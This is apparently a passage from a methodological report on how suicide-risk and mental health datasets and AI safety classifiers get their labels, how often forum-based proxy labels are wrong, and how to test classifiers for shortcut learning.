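The next table covers other well-known datasets. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) combines four datasets, two of which appear here. *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (Garg, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2023) reuses and describes SDCNL. *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023) reuses and describes the University of Maryland data. CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, released the ReachOut data in 2016. They come from an Australian support forum for young people.

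| Dataset | Positive class | Negative class | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle collection | Posts from r/SuicideWatch | Posts from r/teenagers | Post |
| SWMH (54,412 posts) | Posts from the subreddit for a given condition | Posts from the other subreddits | Post |
| SDCNL (1,896 posts) | Posts from r/SuicideWatch | Posts from r/depression | Post |
| Hasan and Saquer, suicidal ideation (37,821 posts) | Posts from r/SuicideWatch | Posts from r/socialanxiety, r/bipolar, r/geopolitics and others | Post |
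| Hasan and Saquer, mental disorder (144,000 posts) | Posts from mental health subreddits | Posts about politics, sports, cycling, travel and similar topics | Post |
| University of Maryland | Users whom raters put at low, moderate or high risk | Users rated as no risk, plus controls who never posted in mental health subreddits | Person |
| ReachOut (1,227 labelled posts) | Posts that need a moderator's attention, at three levels of urgency | Posts that need no action | Post |

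The Kaggle collection and SWMH label each post by the forum it came from, without anyone having to read it. A suicide detector that IBM trained on the Kaggle data therefore learned from forum labels rather than from readers' judgments of suicide risk.

The history of Hasan and Saquer's suicide dataset is less clear. They write that they annotated all 37,821 posts, but the only human review they describe is two people checking 756 of them. For the other 98%, the subreddit is the only documented basis for the label. For their other three datasets, they also searched for users who mentioned their own condition, and people checked 0.7% to 2% of the posts.

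Raters of the University of Maryland data chose among statements such as "I do not see evidence that this person is at risk for suicide", which is a much better basis for a risk label. Ghanadian and colleagues report 993 labelled users, 496 who had posted in r/SuicideWatch and 497 controls, but their four risk classes add up to only 733. Only 196 of those users are labelled "no risk", so most of the controls cannot be in that class, and Ghanadian and colleagues do not account for the rest. This matters because a control whom nobody rated is different from a person whom raters judged to be safe.

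The ReachOut labels are green, amber, red and crisis. Yates and colleagues describe them as levels of the writer's risk of self-harm, but define each by how quickly a moderator should respond. An urgent post can come from a writer who is not at risk, as with the message about the roommate's overdose. An earlier CLPsych dataset, from 2015, used a different proxy. It labelled about 1,800 Twitter users partly by whether they said they had depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

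Garg and colleagues reused the texts in SDCNL but discarded the original labels, and added 3,155 new posts from the same two subreddits. Three trained postgraduate students then labelled the posts for two risk factors for suicide: feeling that one doesn't belong and feeling like a burden to others. The new labels no longer depend on which forum a post came from, but the posts were still selected by forum. Garg and colleagues also dropped posts of more than 300 words, which removed 835 of 4,357 posts, although they had noticed that people write at length when they express these feelings. A label history has to record such filters because relabelling cannot restore the missing posts.

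### How negative examples make a task easy

If the positive examples are about depression and the negative ones are about cycling, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic. Hard negatives are negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones. A dataset without them is a poor test of whether a classifier detects the construct.

Hasan and Saquer's mental disorder dataset has easy negatives. About 26% of the control posts contain a link, compared with 3% of the mental health posts. From the averages they report, mental health posts contain about 28 pronouns per 1,000 characters and control posts about 14, so a program that only counted pronouns would help tell them apart. In their suicide dataset, where the negatives include r/socialanxiety and a forum for personal confessions, the rate is about 31 in both classes. The best classifier reached an F1 of 99.5% on the mental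 disorder dataset and 93.1% on the suicide dataset. The easier negatives may explain some of the gap, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

For the mental disorder dataset, Hasan and Saquer also removed everyone who had posted in both mental health and control subreddits. This keeps people with a disorder out of the control group, but it also removes the most informative posts, such as one by a man with bipolar disorder about his cycling holiday. For a related dataset, they argue that drawing controls from several unrelated forums stops a classifier from relying on topic. That seems wrong, because the classifier can still separate the classes by whether a post is about mental health, however many forums the controls come from.

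Hard negatives cause a different problem when the labels come from forums, because people also write about suicide in r/bipolar and r/depression. If those forums supply the negatives, every such post is labeled "not suicidal". Mathur and colleagues print an edited post from a depression forum whose writer describes holding a gun to their head that night. The more a control forum resembles r/SuicideWatch, the more of these mistakes the dataset is likely to contain. Forum names alone probably can't give a developer negatives that are both hard and correctly labeled, so someone has to read the posts.

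Yates and colleagues partly avoided this problem in RSDD. They matched diagnosed users with controls who posted in similar subreddits, and deleted the diagnosed users' posts about mental health so that a classifier could not identify those users by words that no control uses. This makes it much harder to identify diagnosed users by topic alone. But it also means that RSDD contains no examples of people writing openly about depression, which is the kind of text a chatbot's guardrail most needs to classify correctly.

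### Label sources of general safety classifiers

General guardrails may not have learned from forum labels, even though these labels are common in mental health research. Four papers describe the training data of well-known systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers OpenAI's moderation model, and *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset and classifiers from Nvidia, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI. Later versions may use other data.

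| System | Texts | Source of training labels | Self-harm examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Customer traffic, web pages, public datasets and text from GPT-3 | Mostly people applying a written policy | Total not reported |
| Llama Guard | Anthropic prompts with responses from a Llama model | Meta's in-house red team, applying a written policy | 89 of 13,997 prompts |
| Aegis | Anthropic prompts, many with responses from Mistral | 12 annotators applying a written policy, with at least three labels per text | 190 of about 26,000 labels |
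| WildGuard | Mostly prompts and responses written by language models | Mostly GPT-4, with OpenAI's moderation model for 1,888 prompts | 1,813 prompts in a broader mental health category |

The first three papers rely mainly on human policy labels, and WildGuard relies mainly on model labels. None of the four describes labelling training texts by forum or by a list of keywords. The main uncertainty is how the public data used by OpenAI was labelled. Markov and colleagues included half of the training data from Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, and examples from other academic datasets, but they don't trace how each dataset got its labels.

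Markov and colleagues used forum labels for testing, marking 5,000 Reddit posts as sexual or not according to the subreddit. They called these labels "noisy". They also tried training on labels similar to origin labels. They asked GPT-3 to write harmful or safe texts and labelled each text according to the request, without checking the output. Adding a large amount of this data made the classifier worse.

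Their results also suggest how much a classifier can gain from labelled examples of the text it will screen. They measured performance on OpenAI's traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621.

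A human label can still measure something other than what a developer needs. Llama Guard's policy treats any response to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm as inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if the response is "entirely supportive", so a flag may mean only that a link is missing. Ghosh and colleagues gave annotators a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous texts, which accounts for about 13% of their labels. They trained one classifier that counts these texts as unsafe and another that counts them as safe, so a developer who uses "the Aegis labels" has to specify how those texts are counted.

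The sixth question turns up several documented links between these systems:

- Two of the Aegis classifiers are versions of Llama Guard with further training, so they build on the judgements of Meta's red team.
- WildGuard's training data include 3,099 prompts from the Aegis training set. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label them again, so WildGuard inherits the texts but not the human labels.
- WildGuard inherits actual labels from OpenAI's moderation model, for 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts from real users. These make up about 2% of its training data.
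- Llama Guard, Aegis and WildGuard all use prompts that Anthropic collected for research on harmlessness.

The last three systems share prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Many of these prompts come from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, so they probably include few messages from people in real distress. If so, all three systems could have the same gap.

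WildGuard asked GPT-4 for hard negatives, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, and gave "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" as an example. Inan and colleagues point out that negatives also affect test results. When they tested competing systems on a particular category of harm, they dropped texts that violated other categories. They warn that this may remove hard negatives and make the scores too optimistic.

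### What reviews of the field have counted

*A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, by Gong, Dai and colleagues, is the broadest review of mental health datasets, covering 229 from 2001 to 2025. It concludes that labels mostly come from self-disclosure, membership of a community or weak supervision (rough automatic rules). Only a minority of datasets involve manual verification or clinicians' ratings. The survey does not give an overall percentage for each type.

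Gong and colleagues also argue that the errors in these labels are not random, because people's willingness to disclose a condition varies with stigma, access to care and platform norms. They recommend that developers document where labels come from and involve clinicians when designing a dataset.

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Half relied only on technical metrics such as accuracy and F1, and 36% did not discuss the limitations of their evaluation. These figures describe how researchers evaluate systems, so we can't infer from them how many papers use proxy labels.

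The review is also unclear about how often experts took part. In one table, 52% of papers had no human evaluation and 29% had human evaluation without experts, which leaves 19% with experts. In the text, 54% had no human evaluation and 29% of the remaining papers used no experts, which would leave about 33% with experts. Either way, most papers in the review had no mental health expert check the results.

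Mathur and colleagues instead chose three datasets that were available to researchers and popular as benchmarks, and looked for mismatches between the data and their intended uses. In a Twitter dataset, for example, software had guessed users' age and gender, and researchers then treated the guesses as fact. A study of three datasets can show that such problems occur, but not how common they are.

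### The case for proxy labels

Developers have good reasons to use proxies, most obviously scale. Hasan and Saquer started one of their datasets with more than 3.3 million posts that already had a subreddit attached, whereas the psychiatrist behind the "Beyond the Flag" benchmark labelled 516. Human labelling also takes a lot of work even when no clinicians are involved. Ghosh and colleagues needed 86,736 annotations for their 26,541 texts, and two people to check their quality.

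Proxies can also spare people who are unwell the time that clinical interviews take. Hospital records contain private information, and Gong and colleagues note that privacy and consent rules keep many clinical datasets small and hard to obtain. Public posts avoid these obstacles and include people whom clinics never see. Mathur and colleagues found many posts by people who knew they were suicidal and had tried to get help without success.

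People who write in a support forum haven't agreed to supply training data, and they may see a suicide classifier built from their posts as an intrusion. Yates and colleagues tried to limit the harm by showing annotators only anonymised posts and forbidding anyone who uses RSDD to contact or identify the writers.

Proxies are perhaps most useful for finding rare cases that people then label. Only 0.09% of randomly selected texts from OpenAI's traffic involved self-harm, so annotators would have to read about 1.1 million texts to find 1,000 examples. When Markov and colleagues used an earlier version of their classifier to select texts that were likely to be harmful or hard to classify, the share rose to 1.85%, which reduces the number to about 54,000. They used the classifier's scores only to choose texts, which annotators then labeled. They also included some randomly chosen texts, which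 gives annotators a chance to find kinds of self-harm that the classifier misses.

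## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

An auditor can learn from a label history that a label depends only on a forum's name, but not how often labels assigned this way are wrong. To estimate that, the auditor has people relabel a sample of the texts, a step known as re-annotation, and compares their labels with the originals.

*Robin* (DiPietro, Hazari and Vosoughi, 2022) describes a collection of 1.1 million Reddit posts that labels every post from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from 13 other subreddits as not suicidal. The researchers drew 500 posts from each class and paid crowd workers to answer one question about each: "Is the author of this social media post suicidal?" Five workers read each post, and a majority answered yes for 398 of the 500 posts labelled suicidal and 13 of the 500 labelled not suicidal. By the workers' judgement, about 20% of the positive labels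 and 3% of the negative labels were wrong. But the workers spent only about ten seconds on each post and had no guidance beyond the question, so each had to decide what "suicidal" meant.

### Re-annotating a sample

The sample has to include examples labelled negative as well as positive, because checking only the positives finds false alarms but not missed cases. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) collected posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts". Annotators found no suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 138 of the 707 tagged posts. This check didn't cover posts without such tags, so the paper also checked 200 of its other negative examples and found one suicidal post.

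Annotators should not see the original label or anything that gives it away, such as the subreddit, the username or the search term that retrieved the post. The text can also reveal its source. Posts in r/tifu, for example, always begin with "TIFU", which DiPietro and colleagues deleted. Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts*, where all the posts they annotated came from r/SuicideWatch. In a pilot, they realised that annotators would infer a depressed mood just because someone had posted there.

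Written boundary rules settle the cases that a short definition leaves open, such as jokes, quotations and posts about other people. Hasan and Saquer had no such rules, but their labels needed a careful check because they labelled each post by its forum. Their earlier paper on the same data, *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024), confirms that they labelled all 18,566 posts from r/SuicideWatch suicidal and all posts from the other forums non-suicidal. They justified the non-suicidal label by calling the other forums' subjects "not related to suicidal factors at all", although one of those forums is r/bipolar.

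Two coders checked 756 of these posts using a rubric with two categories. One covered overt intentions, past attempts and concrete plans, and the other covered public affairs and casual conversation. A post by someone who wishes not to wake up fits neither description. Hasan and Saquer report high agreement, but they don't report how many forum labels the coders rejected, which an auditor needs to know.

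At least two people should label each post independently, and the auditor should keep their original answers, because the consensus labels alone don't show which posts were hard to label. In *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram, 2025), two researchers labelled 7,874 Turkish posts and disagreed on 1,335 of them (17%) about whether the post contained suicidal ideation. When so many posts are unclear, the auditor should report the error rate twice, once with the unclear posts counted as true cases and once without them.

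Finally, every error rate needs a confidence interval. Finding one suicidal post among 200 labelled negative gives an error rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.8%. The interval should also account for multiple posts by the same person. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition dataset with 1,635 labelled posts from only 153 users. Posts by the same user tend to be similar, so these 1,635 posts carry less information than the same number by different people. An auditor can account for this by resampling users instead of posts when computing the interval.

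### Weighting the results

Error rates from a sample can be badly misleading if the two classes differ in size. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts carry a positive proxy label, and annotators check 100 posts from each class.

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dataset | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Posts checked | 100 | 100 |
| True cases among them | 60 | 2 |
| Estimated true cases in the dataset | 600 | 1,980 |

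The sample contains 62 true cases, and 60 of them have a positive label, so the proxy's recall looks like 97%. But the annotators read one in 10 of the positives and only one in 990 of the negatives. Each case they found among the negatives therefore represents 990 posts. Since 2% of 99,000 is 1,980, the dataset contains about 2,580 true cases, of which the proxy catches 600. Its recall is about 23%. In general,

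recall = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋),

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of posts with positive and negative labels, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of true cases that annotators find in each class. Precision is simply p₊, here 60%, and needs no weighting.

The 23% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two posts. The 95% interval for two cases in 100 is about 0.24% to 7.0%, or 240 to 6,970 missed cases. Even if the 600 were exact, recall could be anywhere from 8% to 71%. If annotators instead checked 1,000 negatives and found 20 cases, the range for recall would narrow to about 16% to 33%.

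Even if annotators find no cases in a sample of n posts, the true share could be as high as about 3/n, so finding none in 100 negatives is compatible with almost 3,000 missed cases.

The same calculation changes the results for Robin less, because 20% of its posts carry the positive label. Recall falls from 97% in the sample to about 88% after weighting, with a range of roughly 82% to 93% because the number of missed cases is uncertain. DiPietro and colleagues conclude that Robin errs towards labelling too many posts suicidal. That still holds after weighting, but the imbalance is smaller. False positives outnumber missed cases by 102 to 13 in the sample, and by only about 45,000 to 23,000 in the whole dataset.

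An auditor can use reading time more efficiently by checking more posts from sources where missed cases are likely. A classifier that DiPietro and colleagues trained on Robin flagged 7% of posts from r/self, a general discussion forum, compared with 0.2% from r/tifu. Posts from r/self make up 17% of Robin's negatives but about 60% of the negatives that the classifier flags.

An auditor could therefore draw extra posts from r/self, as long as each group of posts gets its own weight and some posts still come from everywhere else.

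### How the definition changes the error rate

Three checks of posts from r/SuicideWatch gave very different results, largely because they asked different questions.

| Source | Reason for rejecting a post | Posts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DiPietro and colleagues | Most crowd workers think the author is not suicidal | 102 of 500 (20%) |
| Feng and colleagues | The post does not explicitly mention suicide | 611 of 1,635 (37%) |
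| Chancellor and colleagues | The post seeks help for someone else or concerns bereavement | About 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

The forum label most obviously misclassifies bereaved relatives and worried friends, but they seem to be rare in r/SuicideWatch, perhaps partly because bereaved people have their own subreddit. Most of the doubtful labels probably belong to people who describe their distress without saying that they want to die.

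The 37% is an error rate for a classifier meant to detect explicit statements, but not for one meant to detect whether the author is at risk, because someone can be in danger without mentioning suicide. Under the chatbot definition set out earlier, many of these posts would be "unclear".

### The Bluesky study

Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, checked labels from a language model. They collected posts from the social network Bluesky that matched lists of keywords, and had Meta's Llama-3-8B label them for two tasks. The tasks were to detect suicidal ideation in the writer and to detect any disclosure of the writer's own mental distress, including anxiety, panic and insomnia.

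Two annotators then independently labelled 276 posts for the suicide task and 250 for the mental health task, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their rules excluded news, advocacy, jokes, hypothetical statements and posts about other people, and counted ambiguous posts as negative. The last row below, which is not in the paper, applies the weighting formula to the paper's counts and assumes that the checked posts were drawn at random from each class.

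| | Suicidal ideation | Mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive labels | 36 | 42 |
| False positives | 2 | 110 |
| Missed cases | 29 | 1 |
| Correct negative labels | 209 | 97 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.276 |
| Recall in the sample | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| Recall after weighting | About 0.73 | About 0.96 |

The model missed many indirect statements about suicide, but on the mental health task it flagged almost everything on the subject, including awareness campaigns and metaphors. Nearly three quarters of its positive labels on that task were wrong.

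Weighting raises recall for suicidal ideation because Llama labeled only 14% of the checked posts positive, compared with 26% of the full collection. The high recall for mental health depends on a single missed case among 98 posts labeled negative, so true recall could be as low as about 82%.

Neither annotator had clinical training, so their labels show whether Llama followed rules that a layperson can apply. A clinician might label some posts differently. The two annotators also agreed less often about mental health than about suicide, and counting ambiguous posts as negative probably added to the false positives. But if many of the 110 false positives are awareness posts and figures of speech, a clinician would probably label those negative too.

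Chhetri and colleagues also trained classifiers on Llama's labels. The best mental health classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 when they scored it against other labels from Llama. But Llama's labels had an F1 of only 0.431 against the human labels, so the classifier had learned to repeat many of Llama's mistakes.

### New labels from people and from models

Papers that promise to examine or correct labels do not always have people read the posts. For their Turkish collection, Dzafic and colleagues had people make every decision about whether a post was suicidal. Two researchers labelled every post, and a domain expert then decided the 1,335 cases in which they disagreed about suicidal ideation. In another 2,305 cases, the researchers agreed on that question but chose different subcategories. ChatGPT and Gemini served as tie-breakers in those cases, and a model's label counted only if it matched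 one of the researchers' labels.

Dzafic and colleagues ran existing suicide classifiers on the three English datasets in the same paper and compared the output with the original labels, without relabelling the data. On the Kaggle collection of posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, two classifiers reached an F1 of about 97%. On a dataset that psychiatrists had labelled using the Columbia scale, the same classifiers scored 55% and 16%. They conclude that models trained on forum labels perform "source attribution", meaning the models identify the subreddit a post came from.

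The contrast suggests that some labels may be wrong, but it doesn't measure how many. The psychiatrists labelled 500 users, while the classifiers scored individual posts, and this mismatch may explain part of the low score.

*Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* (Haque, Reddi and Giallanza, 2021) introduced SDCNL, the dataset of posts labeled by whether they came from r/SuicideWatch or r/depression. To correct the labels, a model converted each post into numbers, sorted the posts into two clusters, and replaced the forum label whenever it was at least 90% confident that a post belonged to the other cluster.

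The method was tested on the psychiatrists' dataset and a set of film reviews, with 10% to 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted. It removed more than half of the errors and wrongly changed fewer than 10% of labels. If that 10% refers to labels that were correct, the method could still raise a dataset's error rate from 10% to almost 14%, because it could fix just over 5% of all labels while spoiling almost 9%.

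A bigger problem is that the added errors were artificial, whereas forum errors follow a pattern. Clustering finds whatever divides the posts most clearly, which could be length, style or topic. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how many SDCNL labels they corrected, because nobody knows the true labels.

They nevertheless replaced the labels in the test set too, and the accuracy of their best classifier rose from 72% to 93%. The classifier used the same numerical representation of the posts as the clustering, so it could easily reproduce the clusters even if they had nothing to do with suicide.

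Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling*, used SWMH, which also has forum labels. Their new labels also came from models and replaced only emotion and topic labels that other models had produced. In each of two stages, they selected the 3,000 training posts about which their classifier was most uncertain within a chosen range, and accepted a new label if its confidence was at least 70%.

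Sekaran and colleagues kept the subreddit labels as "ground truth". Accuracy on those labels rose from 69.65% to 69.74%, or about ten more of the 10,883 test posts. They say that their method significantly reduces label noise, but they had no human labels to measure it against. Their results suggest that a person should check the posts where the classifier confused r/depression with r/SuicideWatch, which happened more than 540 times in each direction. The forum label may be wrong in some of those posts.

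### Labels that go out of date

A label that was correct when someone assigned it can be wrong a few years later. For *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) collected newer tweets from people in the 2015 CLPsych dataset who had disclosed a depression diagnosis. A coder read up to 30 tweets per person from each period and looked for signs of depression, based mainly on the standard diagnostic criteria.

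| Period | Diagnosed users with at least some evidence of depression |
|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 76% |
| 2015–2018 | 45% |
| 2018–2021 | 39% |

So a developer who downloads recent posts by these users and keeps the old label will probably train a classifier on many people who show no sign of depression. The control group also had errors, with about 4% showing strong evidence of depression in the first period, though this is three people out of 83.

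The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The last figure comes from 79 people, so its interval is about 28% to 51%. A doctoral student did all the coding, and two other annotators agreed only moderately with the results. The student also counted any explicit mention of a diagnosis as strong evidence, and the first period includes the disclosures that produced the labels. Some of the drop may therefore reflect people who remained depressed but stopped mentioning it.

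Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording the date of the diagnosis. An auditor who re-annotates such data should also specify the period each label covers and show annotators only posts from that period. A diagnosis from 2015 is close to useless for a chatbot classifier if "current" means the past month.

### Building coverage into the annotation scheme

Re-annotation can only be as good as the categories that annotators use. Chancellor and colleagues designed theirs for content validity. They started with the codes of the National Violent Death Reporting System, which American public health officials use to record the circumstances of suicides from death certificates, coroners and police. This gave them a list of risk factors that did not depend on what people mention on Reddit. They added protective factors, such as supportive relatives and access to care, from other research.

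Two researchers and two students then tried the scheme on 25 posts, and the team changed it where it failed. Because almost everyone in a crisis forum seems depressed, they narrowed "depressed mood" to explicit mentions of a diagnosis or of symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. They added a "cannot tell" option for demographic questions and a space for factors missing from the list. After three more rounds of 20 to 25 posts, two raters independently labelled a fresh set, and their agreement was good on all but one item.

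The raters then labelled 100 posts each. Of these 200 posts, 82% mentioned at least one risk factor and 64% at least one protective factor. The raters took one to three minutes per post, compared with ten seconds for Robin.

Eleven posts contained neither kind of factor. Most were very short, and one described the calm that comes with a final decision to act. That writer may have been in more danger than anyone else in the sample. The scheme covers the circumstances around suicide well, but a crisis classifier also needs labels for intent and urgency, like those in the Columbia scale.

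### When relabelling is not enough

Relabelling works if the necessary posts are already in the dataset but have the wrong labels. Robin probably includes about 23,000 suicidal posts from outside r/SuicideWatch, and annotators who read enough of the negatives will find some of them.

Checking the labels in a dataset cannot find posts that nobody collected. In the Bluesky study, every post had to match a keyword, so the recall of 0.977 applies only to posts that contain a listed term. A post that hinted at suicide in other words was never collected, so it doesn't count as a missed case. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) raises the same objection to keyword searches and instead labels sequences of posts and comments by the same Reddit users.

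Forum data can have similar gaps. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes the Kaggle collection as dominated by explicit suicidal thoughts. To test their system on implicit ones, the researchers used 1,605 posts written by a language model. Such posts can expose a weakness in a classifier, but because a model wrote them, they can't show how often real people hint at suicide or what words they use.

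A developer can look for gaps by counting the confirmed examples of each level and each borderline case in the written definition. In the data that Feng and colleagues used, only 14 of 1,635 posts mention exposure to another person's suicide, and eight mention problems related to sexual orientation. Eight posts are too few for a useful test set, even with better labels. If a category is empty, the developer should first search the rest of the dataset for it, because a sample of 300 posts can contain no examples even when the full dataset of 100,000 contains about 1,000.

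If the classifier is for a chatbot, searching forum posts will never fill some categories, because the posts contain no replies to a chatbot's questions. To fill them, the developer needs conversations with a chatbot and annotators who read each one from the beginning.

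## Testing whether the classifier learned the source or the wording

Relabelling a sample shows which labels are wrong, but not what a classifier has learned from them. A classifier can score well by recognising something that merely correlates with the label, such as a forum's tone. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose every positive example comes from r/SuicideWatch and every negative one from r/teenagers. Then

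P(label "suicidal" | text) = P(source is r/SuicideWatch | text).

The best classifier for these labels is therefore one that recognises posts from r/SuicideWatch. Besides suicidal statements, it can use cues such as mentions of medication and the absence of school gossip. An ordinary test set can't expose this problem because developers usually set aside a random tenth of the data for it, so any cue that predicts the label in training also predicts it in the test.

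Some simple cues are useful. The phrase "kill myself" is informative almost anywhere, but the length of a post may distinguish two forums and still be uninformative in a chatbot conversation. Five tests help an auditor find out which cues a classifier depends on.

### Hold out a whole source

The auditor trains the classifier on every source except one, tests it on the one left out, and compares the result with the score from a random split. This requires several sources, preferably each with both positive and negative examples. A developer whose positive examples all come from r/SuicideWatch can't run the test, because holding out that forum leaves no positive examples to train on.

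A source can also be a person. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in a widely used hate speech dataset and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on a random split of that dataset by recognising one or two people's habits. The auditor should therefore keep all of an author's texts on the same side of the split.

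A classifier can score lower on the held-out source without having used a shortcut, because that source may cover unfamiliar subjects or its annotators may have applied a different definition. The auditor can check for a difference in definitions by relabelling some texts from each source under one set of rules.

### Use negatives from the same forum

If readers have judged individual posts, the auditor can sort the posts into four groups by forum and by whether they express suicidal thoughts. A classifier that detects the forum and one that detects suicidal thoughts will give different results on the two groups where forum and content don't match.

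| Posts | A forum detector flags | A detector of suicidal thoughts flags |
|---|---|---|
| r/SuicideWatch, suicidal | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| r/SuicideWatch, not suicidal | Nearly all | Few |
| Other forums, suicidal | Few | Nearly all |
| Other forums, not suicidal | Few | Few |

A random test split consists mostly of suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch and non-suicidal posts from elsewhere. On these posts, a classifier that learned the source looks the same as one that learned the wording. Robin, the collection that crowd workers checked, could supply the other two groups. Its 102 r/SuicideWatch posts that the workers judged not suicidal are enough to estimate a rough false alarm rate, but its 13 suicidal posts from elsewhere are too few to estimate recall.

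Negatives from related forums are easier to get but harder to interpret. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a language-model screening system, with a prompt based on the Columbia scale, on 250 posts from SWMH. It caught 90% of the r/SuicideWatch posts but also flagged 23% to 24% of the posts from forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, which count as safe in that test. The paper attributes these flags to wrong labels, which is plausible, but the system may also be reacting to distress in general. Someone has to read the flagged posts to find out whether the labels are wrong.

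### Mask the keywords

Next, the auditor lists the words that best predict the positive label, replaces them with a neutral marker and scores the posts again. As a control, the auditor replaces the same number of randomly chosen words in each post, because any damage to a text can change its score.

Suppose a classifier flags 96% of r/SuicideWatch posts. If it flags almost none after "suicide", "kill" and "die" are masked, it will probably miss people who only hint at suicide. If it still flags 90%, it is relying on something else, which could be descriptions of despair or the forum's style. Negative examples from the same forum help to tell these apart.

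Keyword labels fail this test by construction because they depend only on a word list. One filter in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) removes any text that contains a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, whatever the context. The paper cites research showing that such lists suppress writing by sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts.

### Compare minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts with similar wording but different correct labels.

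| Should be flagged | Should not be flagged | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to die" | "I'm dying of laughter" | Literal or figurative meaning |
| "I might kill myself tonight" | "I might kill my phone battery tonight" | The object of the verb |
| "I've written my goodbye note" | "I've written my thank-you note" | Preparation for suicide, without the usual keywords |
| "I want to end it all" | "My brother wanted to end it all" | Whose thoughts they are |

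The first pair is rather loosely matched, because the sentences differ in several words and "laughter" reveals the answer. The more similar the two texts are, the fewer possible explanations there are if the classifier gets one wrong.

The correct answers have to come from the written definition. The annotation guide in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a suitable rule, which excludes metaphors such as "I died laughing" from one of the self-harm labels.

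A classifier should get credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly. Otherwise, one that flags everything gets half the texts right. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave language models roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came close to flagging everything: it missed only 8% of the harmful texts but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite problem, flagging only 10% of the harmless texts but missing 54% of the harmful ones.

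### Paraphrase

Finally, the auditor rewrites texts to change their wording but keep their meaning. Someone who can't see the classifier's output must then check that each label still applies, because rewriting often loses some of the meaning.

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) ran this test on four commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google Cloud and Clarifai. Translating a sentence of a comment into another language and back changed few decisions. But when a language model reworded comments from political subreddits, three of the four services stopped flagging most of the comments they had flagged before.

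Achara and Chhabra also read 100 reworded versions of originally harmful comments from that dataset and judged that 16 had become harmless. Changes in meaning therefore explain some of the changed decisions, but probably not most of them. Toxicity is hard to test this way, though, because rudeness lies partly in the wording, so a politer version of an insult may deserve a lower score.

### IBM's self-harm detector

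*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector from IBM that did well on its test set but badly in use. Zhang and Ren took 40,000 posts from the Kaggle collection of r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers posts, and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. BERT, an older language model, converted each post into numbers, and a small neural network used them to classify the post.

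They then tried the detector on IBM's internal chatbot logs, which contain users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. Five people independently labelled the entries, and Zhang and Ren randomly sampled 20,000 of those on which all five agreed.

| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Reddit posts | 97.15% | 98.13% | 96.03% | 97.07% |
| The same posts, paraphrased | 84.23% | 97.31% | 69.85% | 81.33% |
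| Chatbot logs | 99.35% | 30.19% | 35.96% | 32.8% (recomputed) |
| Chatbot logs, after the repair | 99.88% | 82.18% | 93.26% | 87.37% |

The paper reports an F1 of 16.42% for the original detector on the logs, which can't be right. The printed precision and recall give an F1 of 2 × 0.3019 × 0.3596 / (0.3019 + 0.3596), or about 32.8%.

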